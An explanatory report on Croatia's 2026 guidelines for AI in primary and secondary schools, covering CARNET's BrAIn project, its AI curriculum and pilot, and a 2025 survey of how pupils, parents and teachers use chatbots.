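# Croatia's 2026 guidelines for the use of AI in schools

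## CARNET, the BrAIn project and Croatian schools

On 22 April 2026 the Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public body that provides digital services to schools, announced guidelines for the responsible and pedagogically grounded use of artificial intelligence in Croatia's primary and secondary education. The guidelines are mainly for teachers, but also for everyone else involved in running schools. CARNET produced them within BrAIn, its project on AI in education, with contributions from the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies and the Croatian Catholic University. In its announcement, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published* (2026), CARNET calls the text a "living document" and promises regular updates.

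Sources differ on when the guidelines were published. Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026), a news item from the EU agency for vocational training, gives February 2026 and adds that the guidelines also cover vocational education. The Croatian government gave April in a note to other member states, the Council of the EU's *Navigating the AI Era* (2026). February may be when the authors finished the text.

### CARNET and the services it already ran

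CARNET began in 1991 as a project of what was then the Ministry of Science and Technology, and for a time it was Croatia's only internet provider. In 1995 the government made it an institution by decree. According to its annual work plan, *Plan rada Hrvatske akademske i istraživačke mreže* (2026), CARNET's network now links more than 4,300 institutions and reaches over 99% of the country's educational ones. CARNET also manages the .hr domain and houses the national team that responds to cyberattacks.

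CARNET answers to the Ministry of Science, Education and Youth. The government is its founder, and the minister appoints both the director and the five members of the governing board. In its report on 2025, CARNET (2026) lists two ministry officials, two engineering professors and one staff representative on the board. CARNET's powers are narrower than the ministry's. When teachers asked whether hours spent on a BrAIn course would count towards their weekly workload, CARNET replied that the ministry writes the workload rules and school principals apply them. This reply is in *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv za sudjelovanje* (CARNET, 2025), a set of answers for school staff considering joining the project.

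Most schools knew CARNET long before BrAIn through e-Schools, a much larger programme outlined in Cedefop's *Digitalisation of education*. From March 2015 to August 2018, CARNET ran a pilot in 151 schools, about a tenth of the total. At the start, 82% of them ranked as digital beginners, the second of five levels on a scale of "digital maturity"; by the end, 98% had reached the third level or higher. That is a large shift, but the scale rates schools and doesn't directly measure what their pupils learned. The second phase covered 1,317 schools, nearly all in the country, cost over 170 million euros and ended in 2023. It left behind mostly equipment and teaching material. CARNET's *Put prema digitalnoj zrelosti* (2023) lists wired and wireless networks at more than 2,400 school sites, over 85,000 laptops for staff and classrooms, and 1,440 model lesson plans for individual subjects.

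e-Dnevnik, the electronic gradebook, is probably the service that families know best. Teachers enter grades, absences, notes and test dates. A class teacher can see everything about the pupils in the class, while a subject teacher sees only the data for that subject. According to CARNET's *e-Dnevnik for Students and Parents*, pupils have their own access and parents log in through the state's e-Citizens portal. e-Dnevnik takes pupils' details from e-Matica, the ministry's central register, at the start of each school year, and grades and absences are transferred back at the end. At the end of 2025 CARNET counted 448,253 pupils in the system, practically every pupil in the country, and 72,560 teachers, in nearly 1,400 schools.

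Pupils and school staff also get a CARNET account, which gives them free access to Microsoft 365 and Google's classroom tools. By the end of 2025, 387,000 people had activated the Microsoft package. By the time CARNET published guidance on AI in the classroom, it had also invited principals, as part of BrAIn, to take up licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, for their teaching staff.

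### Primary school, secondary school and three kinds of course

Croatian children start primary school at six or seven and stay for eight years. One teacher takes most lessons in the first four grades, and specialists teach the separate subjects from the fifth grade on. Državni zavod za statistiku, the national statistics office, counted 891 primary schools at the end of the 2024/25 school year, plus 1,052 attached branch schools and departments (*Osnovne škole, kraj šk. g. 2024./2025. i početak šk. g. 2025./2026*, 2026). Secondary school lasts up to four years. Some pupils go to a gymnasium for a general education that prepares them for university, and others train for a trade or profession in a vocational programme. In autumn 2025, roughly 40,000 pupils started secondary school, with a choice of 166 programmes at 408 institutions.

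A compulsory subject, such as mathematics, is one that every pupil in the grade or programme must take. An elective subject here means a *fakultativni predmet*, which a secondary pupil can choose to take on top of the compulsory ones if the school offers it. An extracurricular activity is more like a club. It takes place outside regular lessons and depends on a teacher willing to run it and pupils willing to come.

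BrAIn's own course on AI is an extracurricular activity in primary school and an elective in secondary school, taught for 35 hours a year, or about one a week. CARNET sets no minimum number of pupils and lets schools shorten the course or teach it within other subjects. Because the course is optional, a pupil can finish secondary school without taking it. The guidelines are meant for a wider audience, since a history or chemistry teacher whose pupils use a chatbot needs advice whether or not the school teaches a course about AI.

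### BrAIn: money, partners and strands of work

BrAIn's full title is "Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education". The project runs from 1 September 2023 to 1 September 2029 and has a budget of 15,993,222 euros. The European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main fund for employment, skills and social inclusion, supplies 85% of it (13,594,238.70 euros), and the Croatian state budget supplies the other 15%, according to the project's home page, CARNET's *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*. The total budget is less than a tenth of what the second phase of e-Schools cost, and it pays for different things. BrAIn buys no new equipment for schools and does not fund the teaching of the course.

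CARNET leads the project and has three partners. The Agency for Vocational Education and Training and Adult Education, a state body, supported the work on the secondary-school course. The Croatian Catholic University studies how digital technology affects children. The Croatian Association for Artificial Intelligence (CroAI) helped take pupils from eight schools to visit companies that work with AI in 2025, including the carmaker Rimac Automobili and the sports-data firm Sofascore. People from all three partners also advised the group that wrote the curricula. The Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies, which worked on the guidelines, is not listed as a partner.

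In its note to the Council of the EU, the government justified the project by listing five things Croatia lacked: a structured path for learning about AI in schools, continuous training for teachers, evidence for policymakers, a way to use AI in classrooms without harming children's rights and privacy, and computing infrastructure under national control. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*, a promotional entry on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform website, puts more weight on the labour market. It cites a wide gap in digital skills, fewer ICT specialists than the EU average, and differences between regions. The guidelines fit the needs in the government's note far better than these labour-market concerns.

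CARNET divides the work into four strands, the first of which produced the guidelines. This strand covers the curricula, training for teachers, principals and professional associates (school psychologists, librarians and similar specialists), teaching materials on topics with little available in Croatian, and research on pupils' wellbeing. The research began with a pilot that used focus groups, interviews and questionnaires, and its results informed the guidelines. A longer study will then track pupils' habits with technology over several years.

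The second strand is called "smart recommendations", and its most visible product is the Virtual Learning Assistant, a Croatian-language AI tutor. The strand is based on learning analytics, the analysis of data about pupils' work to track their progress or flag those who may need help. In outline, analysts gather records that schools already hold, such as grades, absences and finished exercises. They look for patterns that preceded good or bad results in past years, build a statistical model from those patterns, and apply it to current pupils. A teacher then sees the outcome on a dashboard, perhaps as a warning that a pupil's work in mathematics is slipping.

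CARNET planned to let pupils compare their achievements with those of their peers, and to give parents, teachers and school staff early warnings when a pupil's behaviour departed from the usual. *BrAIn*, a slide presentation on the project by Dobrić, lists e-Dnevnik as one source of the data. The plan had narrowed somewhat by May 2026, when the government told the Council that the assistant would need parental consent and would not share sensitive data such as grades. Whatever the final design, such warnings are based on probabilities, so the model will flag some pupils who are fine and miss others who are in trouble. CARNET expected that people would misread the results and set aside part of the strand to train them.

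The remaining two strands have little to do with lessons. One automates school network management, so that software can detect faults and trace their causes before anyone in a classroom notices. The other covers cybersecurity, with a system that handles attacks automatically and better scanning of Croatian websites for weak points. CARNET argues that cybersecurity belongs in the project because a project that collects this much data about children has to be able to protect it.

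The technology magazine Bug (Bug.hr) reported in *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne* that the BrAIn course had run in 121 primary and 84 secondary schools by 1 September 2026. That is about one primary school in seven. The government's note from May gave a figure of 240 schools for the pilot alone, which is hard to reconcile with Bug's total of 205. On either figure, most Croatian schools had not taught the course when the guidelines came out.

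### What a chatbot does, and why homework and grades feel it first

A generative AI chatbot is a program that answers a typed or spoken request with newly composed text. It uses a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After a great many steps, the model predicts text extremely well. Developers then train it further on sample answers and ratings of its replies, until the output reads like help from a competent assistant. When a pupil types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats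 until the reply is complete.

No step in that basic cycle checks a sentence against the facts. Where the training text covers a subject thoroughly, the probable continuation is usually also true, which is why chatbots are right so often. But a pupil might ask when a minor Dalmatian poet published a second collection. The training text may mention the poet only a handful of times, but it contains thousands of sentences of the form "the collection appeared in [year]", so the model can produce one with a plausible date. That sentence will be as fluent as a correct answer. Fluency is at least a rough sign of knowledge in people, so readers treat it as one in chatbots too, and it misleads them. Training can make this worse if the ratings favour confident replies over admissions of uncertainty.

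Many current chatbots search the web or run calculations before they reply, which prevents many errors. The best ones now make few mistakes on school mathematics. The remaining errors are harder to catch, partly because a pupil who has had twenty correct answers in a row sees little reason to check the next one.

For homework, however, the correct answers are the bigger problem. A teacher who marks an essay infers that the pupil who handed it in can do what the task required. That inference is fairly safe in an exam hall. But homework is done out of the teacher's sight, it is mostly written, and it tends to consist of standard tasks, which chatbots complete well, so even a flawless essay may say little about the pupil's ability. Dobrić reports from BrAIn's pilot research that around 26% of primary pupils and 40–50% of secondary pupils turn to AI for learning almost daily, to look things up,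 to get explanations and to get help with homework. Those figures include both pupils who ask for a second explanation of fractions and then solve the exercises alone, and pupils who copy out the solutions, although the first group is in a much better position.

Grades rest partly on such work. A mark that a teacher enters in e-Dnevnik feeds into the final grade, which goes to the central register, and primary-school grades count when pupils apply to secondary school. A pupil who did the homework unaided can therefore lose a place to one who had help.

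Teachers can also use a chatbot for marking, with the same risk of a fluent but wrong assessment. CARNET is a partner in AISE, a 400,000 euro EU Erasmus+ project that runs until 15 December 2026. According to CARNET, the partners are building a platform to assess secondary pupils' skills and predict their results from essays, questionnaires and homework. The predictions depend on pupils having written the essays themselves.

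## Earlier guidance and the AI curriculum, 2022 to 2026

### What teachers could already consult

Croatian teachers could read European advice on AI in their own language well before CARNET published its guidelines. The European Commission's *Etičke smjernice namijenjene nastavnom osoblju za upotrebu umjetne inteligencije i podataka*, a booklet of ethical guidelines for teachers and school heads, appeared in the autumn of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts who worked on it were therefore thinking mainly of learning analytics, including data on the clicks, keystrokes and opened pages of a pupil practising mathematics on a computer. Their advice applies much better to BrAIn's "smart recommendations" than to essays written by a chatbot.

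The booklet is based on four considerations. Human agency means that people can make their own choices and take responsibility for their actions. Fairness covers equal treatment and equal access. Humanity means respecting a person's identity, integrity and dignity, so that pupils aren't treated as mere data. Justified choice means that a school makes decisions about AI openly, bases them on facts, and involves the people affected.

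To make these usable, the Commission wrote questions for schools to ask before and during the use of an AI system. One is whether learners can opt out if nobody has adequately addressed their concerns. AI Pioneers, an EU-funded project on AI in education, includes the same question in its scheme for judging AI tools. If a school wants a program that chooses each pupil's mathematics exercises, and one family objects to the data collection, the school has to work out beforehand whether that pupil can do the exercises some other way, and who would prepare them, to answer the question. But answering it doesn't settle what the school should do if there is no other way.

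The booklet also responds to common beliefs about AI, including that it is too hard to understand and that it will undermine teachers. The European Commission answers that teachers need to know only the basic mechanisms and limits of these systems. Its answer to the belief that AI systems are untrustworthy is weaker, because it relies on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, which was then only a proposal. The Commission concedes that there was little research on how AI affects education.

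The European Commission published a revised edition, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence*, in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, the Commission wanted to account for the spread of generative AI and the AI Act, which had by then become law. Like the first edition, the revised edition is not binding.

For more than three years, the Commission's text contained little direct guidance on chatbots. Much of the guidance Croatian teachers did have came from other teachers. *Umjetna inteligencija u obrazovanju* (Kralj, Blažić and colleagues, 2024) is a handbook of about 50 pages for teachers, principals and professional associates. Its ten authors wrote it for Suradnici u učenju ("Partners in Learning"), an association of educators, and the Agency for Electronic Media and UNICEF published it in April 2024 as part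 of a media literacy campaign. Lidija Kralj, the first author, had also been in the expert group behind the Commission's 2022 booklet.

Activities make up more than half of the handbook. Pupils can test how a chatbot handles emotions, examine convincing fakes, or discuss who owns an AI-generated picture. Teachers can try out AI for preparing materials, adapting them to pupils who need support, and marking. Both sets include an activity on relying too much on AI. The pupils' activities are only for children over 13, with a teacher supervising.

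One passage describes an imaginary teacher's ordinary day. He starts by reading AI-generated reports on his pupils, he has prepared a chatbot for every pupil, and his virtual assistant writes the marking criteria. He says he still lacks only a reliable, transparent and accountable tool to do the marking. The passage ends with the question of whether this is already reality or a future readers don't really want. This is a good way to start a staff-room discussion, but it is less useful to a teacher who needs to know whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework.

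Kralj and colleagues seem to have been aware of that gap. They list a lack of clear guidelines on using AI, particularly guidelines for protecting children and young people, as one of its risks. Their handbook has a chapter of ethical guidelines, but an association can't set rules for schools.

The *EducationalAI Guide Summary* (2026), a 14-page document in Croatian, explains education leaders' legal obligations in three steps: EU law, national and regional law, and the requirements of public bodies. CARNET's *Guidelines for introducing artificial intelligence into the educational environment*, part of an online course for teachers, draws on recommendations from the Commission and UNESCO. By 2026, teachers had plenty of advice but no single Croatian text that colleagues, parents and the principal would all recognise as the reference.

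### The guidelines in the OECD's database

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists a Croatian document in its public database of AI policies that may be another piece of earlier guidance. It is called *Smjernice za učinkovitu primjenu umjetne inteligencije u osnovnoškolskom i srednjoškolskom obrazovanju*, or "Guidelines for the effective application of artificial intelligence in primary and secondary education". It sounds very similar to the document CARNET announced in April 2026, and the two are easy to confuse.

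The guidelines with *učinkovitu* ("effective") in their Croatian title are probably a different document from CARNET's. The OECD's overview of Croatian initiatives includes only one set of guidelines for education, under the English title "Guidelines for Ethical Application of AI in Education", and gives 2024 as its start year. "Ethical" is an odd translation of *učinkovitu*, but the database has another loosely translated title. *AI subject curricula*, its entry for the BrAIn course, turns "From Concept to Application" into "From Theory to Practice". If the English and Croatian titles refer to the same document, it is about two years older than CARNET's. CARNET also describes its own text differently, as guidelines for "responsible and pedagogically sound" application.

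The author is harder to establish. The 2024 handbook has the right date, and its ethics chapter contains "Guidelines for the ethical use of artificial intelligence in education", which almost matches the OECD's English title. But the Croatian title doesn't match, so the identification is a guess.

A Slovene study gives some indirect support. In *Analiza mednarodnih nacionalnih smernic za uporabo umetne inteligence v učenju in poučevanju*, Čotar Konrad and Lebeničnik (2025) compared seven national or regional documents on generative AI in schools, from countries including Norway, Spain and the United States. They ran the documents through the AI tools NotebookLM and ChatGPT and compared the output, so their summaries need some caution. For Croatia they used the handbook, which came from an association. This suggests that in 2025 either no official text existed or it was very hard to find,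 even for researchers in a neighbouring country.

### From pilot to full course

While guidance for teachers accumulated piecemeal, CARNET was developing a course for pupils. Croatia's national plan for education up to 2027 had listed a lack of curricula on new technologies as an obstacle. *Generative AI and the Croatian Educational System* (Mladenović, 2025) summarises the plan as calling for AI curricula in both compulsory and extracurricular teaching. BrAIn has delivered only the extracurricular part.

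CARNET published *Umjetna inteligencija* (2024), the first version of its AI curriculum for primary schools, together with a counterpart for secondary schools. According to Dobrić, schools piloted the course in 2024/25 in grades 7 and 8 of primary school and grades 2 and 3 of secondary school. Teachers evaluated it in 2025, and CARNET then revised it and extended it to more grades. Mladenović dates the start to 2023/24, but CARNET's curriculum documents also place the pilot in 2024/25.

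New editions for grades 5 and 6 and for the first two years of secondary school appeared in 2025. The last part, for the third and fourth years of secondary school, is dated August 2026. When the school year started on 1 September 2026, the course covered every grade from the fifth to the end of secondary school. The course has 32 hours in the final year instead of the usual 35 because that year is shorter. Cedefop notes that the additions allow vocational pupils to take AI as an elective in all four years.

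CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026), the edition for the oldest pupils, lists nine authors. Most teach computer science, mathematics or languages, and one co-founded a technology company. Two of the nine, Arjana Blažić, who led the group, and Darko Rakić, had co-written the 2024 handbook, so some of the same ideas appear in both documents.

Computer science teachers are the obvious choice to run the course, but any interested teacher may do so. CARNET calls the curricula "neither an obligation nor a limitation", and teachers can choose the learning outcomes that suit their pupils and teach them in any order. This makes the course easy to adopt, particularly for teachers who can spare only a few lessons, but two pupils who have taken it may have learned quite different things.

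### What pupils learn at each age

Every edition has the same two domains. In the first, pupils learn how AI works and use it. The second covers responsible use, including privacy, false content, honesty in schoolwork and the effects of technology on wellbeing. The main change with age is how much the teacher does for the pupil.

In the edition of CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025) for grades 5 and 6 (grade 5 pupils are ten or eleven), pupils start with AI they already know, such as robot vacuum cleaners, automatic subtitles and video recommendations, and compare artificial with human intelligence. They enter prepared prompts (instructions to an AI tool) and build simple quizzes or branching stories using "if–then" logic. They also learn what a deepfake is, why they shouldn't type personal data into a chatbot, and how to check an AI-generated text against a textbook. One suggested debate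 topic is whether AI tools may do homework for pupils.

In grade 6, pupils change the prepared prompts themselves and learn how an AI system learns from data. In a typical exercise, they collect pictures of fruit and vegetables and train an image-recognition tool on them. The class then prepares a good set of pictures and a bad one and compares the results. This can show pupils how carelessly chosen pictures lead the tool to make mistakes, such as confusing lemons with tennis balls. They also practise stating which parts of a piece of work are their own and which came from an AI tool.

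This conflicts somewhat with the handbook, which reserved its activities for children over 13, because fifth- and sixth-graders are younger. The CARNET edition addresses the problem partly through supervision, since pupils in grade 5 mostly use AI tools with the teacher's help. It also includes advice on tools suitable for the pupils' age, and sixth-graders learn about age limits and parental consent. Teachers still have to find tools whose terms allow eleven-year-olds to use them.

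Dobrić reports that pupils in the original pilot's grades created digital content with AI and learned to recognise security threats, cyberbullying and plagiarism. They also learned to credit authors and discussed how technology can harm emotional wellbeing.

The last two years of secondary school are much more demanding. In the third year, pupils study how chatbots can look up documents before answering, and how AI agents carry out tasks with some independence. They choose a problem from their school or town, design a digital solution with AI, and document its limits. They also compare what they achieve with and without AI, and judge how using it affects their reasoning and creativity.

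In the fourth and final year, pupils train models on real and on artificially generated data and compare the two. Other tasks include practising a job interview with a chatbot and investigating how much energy and water data centres consume. One suggested project is to draft the school's rules for responsible AI use, with a procedure for when something goes wrong.

The CARNET edition for these years also advises teachers on grading. It recommends assessing the process as well as the result: why and how a pupil used AI, whether the pupil checked the output, and what the pupil contributed. This is sensible because a flawless essay may reveal little about the pupil who submitted it. However, it takes time, as the teacher has to talk to pupils or read their notes as well as the finished work. The edition also recommends that feedback from AI tools support learning and that teachers monitor it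 closely, since the law treats AI systems used for assessment as high-risk.

CARNET describes the April 2026 guidelines as the basis for implementing the course, but the course came almost two school years before them. The reading list in the August 2026 edition of the curriculum omits the guidelines, although it includes the 2024 handbook, both editions of the Commission's guidelines and guidance from the US state of Vermont. The curriculum may have been mostly finished before April, but the list also includes a draft of EU Council conclusions consulted on 20 May.

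### What pupils and teachers made of the pilot

Two evaluations accompanied the pilot. One was an April 2025 survey of 135 pupils at 16 vocational schools who had taken the elective. According to Cedefop, most thought the subject valuable for their future occupation, their digital literacy and their creativity. Some had trouble seeing how it related to their own trade, and some worried that AI would replace human workers. Dobrić summarises similar feedback from pupils, who liked the practical work, the relaxed atmosphere, the discussions of ethics and their teachers' commitment.

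The results are positive, but all the pupils had chosen the course and so were likely to favour it, and there were only about eight respondents per school. A survey of opinions also can't show whether pupils became better at spotting a chatbot's wrong answers. The complaints are probably more informative than the praise. If pupils who volunteered for the course couldn't always connect it to their future work, pupils in a compulsory version would raise the same objection much more often.

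The other evaluation was action research with 28 teachers. In action research, practitioners study their own work while they do it. A teacher identifies a problem, changes something in the next lessons, records what happens, and adjusts the teaching again, a cycle that can repeat several times. For instance, if pupils lose interest during an explanation of algorithms, the teacher might try an example from a computer game instead and keep or drop it depending on how the class reacts.

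The method is useful for finding out what works in a real classroom with limited time, but less useful for measuring effects. The teacher who taught the lesson usually also judges it, there is normally no comparison group, and teachers who volunteer for such research tend to be keen on the subject already.

According to Dobrić's summary of teachers' feedback on the course, pupils were very interested in AI, and were more motivated when an activity started from real life and let them investigate for themselves. Projects with the local community worked well, as did making materials for pupils with special needs and explaining algorithms through computer-controlled game characters. More than 90% of the teachers planned to continue with AI activities. Their main difficulty was lack of time, and they wanted more training, teaching materials and examples of good practice.

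The CARNET edition records that, for grades 5 and 6, advisers reported the results of the action research to the people who wrote the later editions. It is harder to trace which changes came from the research, but several details match the teachers' comments: sixth-graders program the behaviour of characters with conditional commands, and each grade comes with a long list of suggested activities. The third year of secondary school has a separate learning outcome on careers, in which pupils compare AI-related occupations and assess their own prospects. It looks like a response to the vocational pupils who couldn't see the relevance, though the authors don't present it as one.

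CARNET had planned training before the feedback came in. In *QA BrAIn* (2025), a list of answers for interested staff, it promised courses to support the curriculum from 2024/25 and courses on wider AI topics from 2025/26. Teachers could attend without joining the project. CARNET can do least about the complaint over time, because teachers may leave out parts of the course but still have to find room for the rest.

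### How many schools took part

The published numbers differ. Mladenović reports 293 teachers in 248 schools and more than 1,000 pupils. CARNET's entry on the EU's digital skills platform gives 240 schools and 370 educators. The figure of 240 schools also appears elsewhere, with nearly 5,200 pupils and over 400 teachers. Bug's September 2026 count is 205 schools.

The figures differ partly because of timing. Mladenović's would mean four pupils per school, too few for a normal group, so the pupil count probably dates from early in the pilot, when many schools had only just signed up. The number of teachers then rises from 293 to 370 to over 400, as expected in a growing project. With 5,200 pupils and 400 teachers, each teacher has about 13 pupils. The ratio is similar in vocational schools. According to Dobrić, 110 teachers and 1,555 pupils from 60 of these schools took part in 2025/26, or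 about 14 pupils per teacher. The larger figures therefore look realistic for a course taught in small groups.

The most likely explanation for the drop from 240 schools to 205 is that about 240 joined the project and about 205 taught the course. Some teachers probably changed jobs, couldn't find enough interested pupils or ran out of time. Alternatively, the counts may cover different periods, since Dobrić uses "pilot" for both 2025/26 and the year before. No source confirms either explanation. The safer figure for the number of schools where pupils had lessons is 205, though it doesn't show how many of the 35 hours each school taught.

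The uncertainty matters less because even 5,200 pupils are only a little over 1% of the roughly 448,000 in e-Dnevnik. Teacher training by CroAI, BrAIn's partner association, had a wider reach than the course. Mladenović reports that the training introduced over 2,700 school staff in 13 counties to the basics of AI. What the other 99% of pupils learn at school about using a chatbot depends on their ordinary teachers, most of whom have never taught the course.

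## The 2025 school survey and the recommendations drawn from it

By the start of 2025, Croatian schools had a pilot course on AI and several sources of advice, but no study had asked pupils, parents and school staff together how they were using the technology. Researchers from the Croatian Catholic University, CARNET's partner in BrAIn, surveyed all three groups between January and May. "Use of Digital Technology and the Well-being of Children and Young People" also covered the risks pupils meet online and the ways parents try to protect them. CARNET and the university released recommendations drawn from the answers in March 2026, and the April guidelines are partly based on the same research.

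### Who took part

The education ministry and the Catholic University of Croatia's ethics committee approved the research in advance, according to the university's *Start of the Preliminary Research in the BrAIn Project*. In January 2025 the team met principals, professional associates and teachers in 20 schools across the country. *Data collection has begun within the pilot research of the BrAIn project* (2025) invited any other interested school to get in touch by 17 February. The team ended up with 46 schools, 24 primary and 22 secondary, in 16 of Croatia's 21 counties (counting the city of Zagreb as one).

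Questionnaires were filled in by 3,913 pupils, 924 parents or guardians and 382 teachers. The team also held 92 focus groups with 299 pupils, 51 parents and 128 teachers, and interviewed 23 professional associates and 22 principals. These numbers come from the Catholic University of Croatia's *Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Increasingly Present in Education* (2026). In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Education in Croatia*, the research leader, Merkaš (2026), gives a total of more than 5,700 "voices". That is the sum of all the groups, so a pupil who filled in a questionnaire and also joined a focus group may count twice.

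Merkaš calls the design "convergent", meaning that the researchers collect questionnaire data and focus group discussions over the same period and use each to interpret the other. For example, a questionnaire might show that a quarter of a school's pupils use a chatbot most days, and a focus group could then show whether they ask it to explain photosynthesis or to write the whole biology report. This suits the subject well, because "using AI" on a questionnaire can cover many different activities.

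### What pupils do with AI

Pupils use digital technology mostly for entertainment, communication and social media. For school they mainly use office and presentation software, online quizzes and apps that solve mathematical problems. They have also quickly started using AI tools, nearly always chatbots. About 26% of primary pupils and 40–50% of secondary pupils use these tools for learning almost daily. A secondary teacher who sets written homework therefore has to assume that many pupils will use a chatbot for it.

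Pupils mostly want information, explanations and help with assignments, which can mean a hint or a finished essay. For a better idea of the mix, there is a separate survey by the research network EU Kids Online (2026), *European Children's Use and Understanding of Generative AI*, which asked 1,024 Croatian children aged 9 to 16 what they had used generative AI for in the past month. It found that 42% had used it to write essays or stories for schoolwork, and 36% to summarise or explain a longer text. The averages across 17 European countries were 33% and 35%, so Croatian children were well above average for writing but close to average for summaries and explanations. Writing an essay with AI can mean several things, but Croatian pupils don't seem to use chatbots mainly as tutors.

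Merkaš sums up pupils' habits as "Speed is attractive. Verification is fragile." On this view, the danger is that pupils hide their use of AI and don't check its output. Pupils do seem to know that they should check. *Understanding and Using Artificial Intelligence in Croatian Schools* (Kralj and Dasović Šebalj, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 2,514 pupils for Partners in Learning, the association behind the 2024 handbook. Around 80% recognised that AI can be inaccurate or biased, and around 70% thought it important to verify what it produces. These figures don't show how many pupils actually check AI answers when homework is due the next day.

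On average, pupils in the university's study had a positive opinion of digital technology at school and felt they had enough support in using it. CARNET's *Digital technologies and artificial intelligence are increasingly present in education* (2026) describes both answers as being about digital technology in general, so they are weak evidence that pupils feel well guided on AI.

Merkaš also reports that every day 15–20% of pupils encounter risky content online and 3–5% behave riskily online. Most of this probably has little to do with chatbots. But EU Kids Online found that 9% of the Croatian children had made a deepfake with AI in the past month, the highest share of any country in the survey, where the average was 4%. For a school dealing with bullying, the deepfake figure may matter more than the one about essays.

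### What parents fear and what teachers ask for

Parents are fairly relaxed about digital technology. They think it helps children work together on school tasks and helps schools and families communicate. They are warier of AI and worry above all that children will rely on it too much and stop thinking critically. According to Merkaš, 84% of the parents think AI could reduce face-to-face communication, and 70% fear negative effects on children's development and well-being. Only 41% would support or encourage their child's use of AI. The remaining 59% aren't necessarily opposed, since some may have no settled view.

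The highest figure, 87%, is the share of parents who would like insight into their children's interactions with AI tools. Merkaš reasonably reads the answers as a request for shared rules, but parents who want to see a child's conversations with a chatbot also want to supervise, and a sixteen-year-old may not welcome that. Parents also see some promise in AI, mostly for personalised learning and for helping children study. Those who know more about digital technology and AI, and who use technology with their children more often, have a better opinion of AI.

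Teachers use digital technology for presenting material, revision and administration, and consider it indispensable to teaching. They use AI much less, mainly to prepare lessons. They see potential in personalised learning and in assistive technology, such as software that reads text aloud to pupils who struggle with reading.

They asked for training, available tools and clear guidelines. According to Merkaš, the obstacles they named were devices, stable internet, technical support, licences and the lack of concrete examples for their own subjects. The first two are surprising, because e-Schools had recently spent over 170 million euros, much of it on devices and internet. Either the equipment doesn't reach every classroom or it has already begun to age, and BrAIn has no money to replace it.

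Kralj and Dasović Šebalj portray teachers as more enthusiastic about AI. Of the 399 teachers in their survey, 94% used AI tools at least occasionally, and 69% did so sometimes or often. The two accounts are compatible if most teachers have tried a chatbot but few rely on one. An association of educators with a strong interest in AI is also likely to have reached teachers who share that interest.

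The Catholic University of Croatia reported in *BrAIn at CUC2025* (2025) that Lovro Knežević, a member of the research team, presented the opinions of principals and professional associates on AI in schools at CARNET's user conference in April 2025. The March 2026 announcements unfortunately contain no separate findings for either group, although principals will have to put any rules into practice.

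### How far the results carry

The main weakness is the choice of schools. All 46 were taking part in BrAIn, so each presumably had at least one staff member who cared about AI. At least 26 of them joined after the January meetings, some perhaps because of the open invitation. These schools probably have more pupils who use AI, and more teachers who approve of it, than the average Croatian school. The complaints about devices and internet are more convincing for the same reason, because schools with less interest in AI are unlikely to be better equipped.

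Other surveys suggest that the headline figures aren't enormously biased. In the Partners in Learning survey, the share of pupils who use AI "often or always" rises from about 12% among 7- to 10-year-olds to 52–55% in the secondary-school age groups, close to the university's 40–50%. EU Kids Online found that 79% of the Croatian children had used generative AI in the past month: 66% of those aged 11–12, 81% at 13–14 and 91% at 15–16. This is also consistent with the university's figures, since monthly use should be far more common than daily use.

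Because of these age differences, the 26% average for primary pupils is likely to be too high for ten-year-olds and too low for fourteen-year-olds, so teachers can learn little from it.

Sample size is less of a problem, though the 3,913 pupils give less precision than their number suggests. Pupils at the same school share teachers, friends and habits, so 85 pupils from one school (the average here) provide less information than 85 pupils from 85 schools. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per school and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between schools. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 84 × 0.05 = 5.2, and the 3,913 pupils would give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 750. Assuming that half of them were in primary school, the margin of error on the 26% would be about 4.5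 percentage points instead of 2. The gap between primary and secondary pupils is large enough to remain clear after that correction, but no such formula can correct for any bias caused by schools volunteering to take part.

The evidence is weakest for parents. The study collected one parent questionnaire for every 4.2 pupil questionnaires, or about 20 parent questionnaires per school. The focus groups had one parent to almost six pupils, or about one parent per school. Parents who answer a questionnaire about technology are also probably not typical. The study understates how worried parents are if digitally confident parents, who were more positive, were more likely to respond, and overstates it if worried parents were. The teacher sample is also small, with 382 teachers, or about eight per school.

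All the answers are self-reported. Pupils may not remember how often they used a chatbot, and those who copy from one have a reason to understate it in a questionnaire they receive through their school. Others may exaggerate their use because everybody in the class is using one. Understatement seems more likely for homework, so pupils could well be copying more than they report.

A single survey also can't establish cause. At a psychologists' conference in November 2025, Ana Žulec Ivanković presented the study's results on the relationship between pupils' use of AI tools and their well-being (the talk is listed in the Catholic University of Croatia's *Members of the BrAIn Project Research Group*). If such data showed that daily chatbot users were more anxious about school, the survey could not establish whether AI was making them anxious, anxious pupils were turning to chatbots for help,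 or a heavy workload was causing both the anxiety and the chatbot use.

The researchers seem well aware of these limits. They called the work "pilot" or "preliminary" research throughout, which describes it better than "landmark" baseline study, the phrase CARNET uses to promote it on the EU's digital skills platform. The answers are also from spring 2025, and pupils have since had well over a year to form new habits with much more capable tools.

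### Following pupils until 2029

The Catholic University of Croatia plans to run the main study, which is meant to do what the pilot couldn't, in the school years 2025/26, 2026/27 and 2027/28. The second of those years is now under way. In its note to the Council of the EU, the government dates the longitudinal study from 2023 to 2029, but those are the dates of BrAIn as a whole, and they leave the last year or so for analysis. The government says the study tracks pupils' habits with digital technology and how those habits affect their emotional, social and cognitive well-being.

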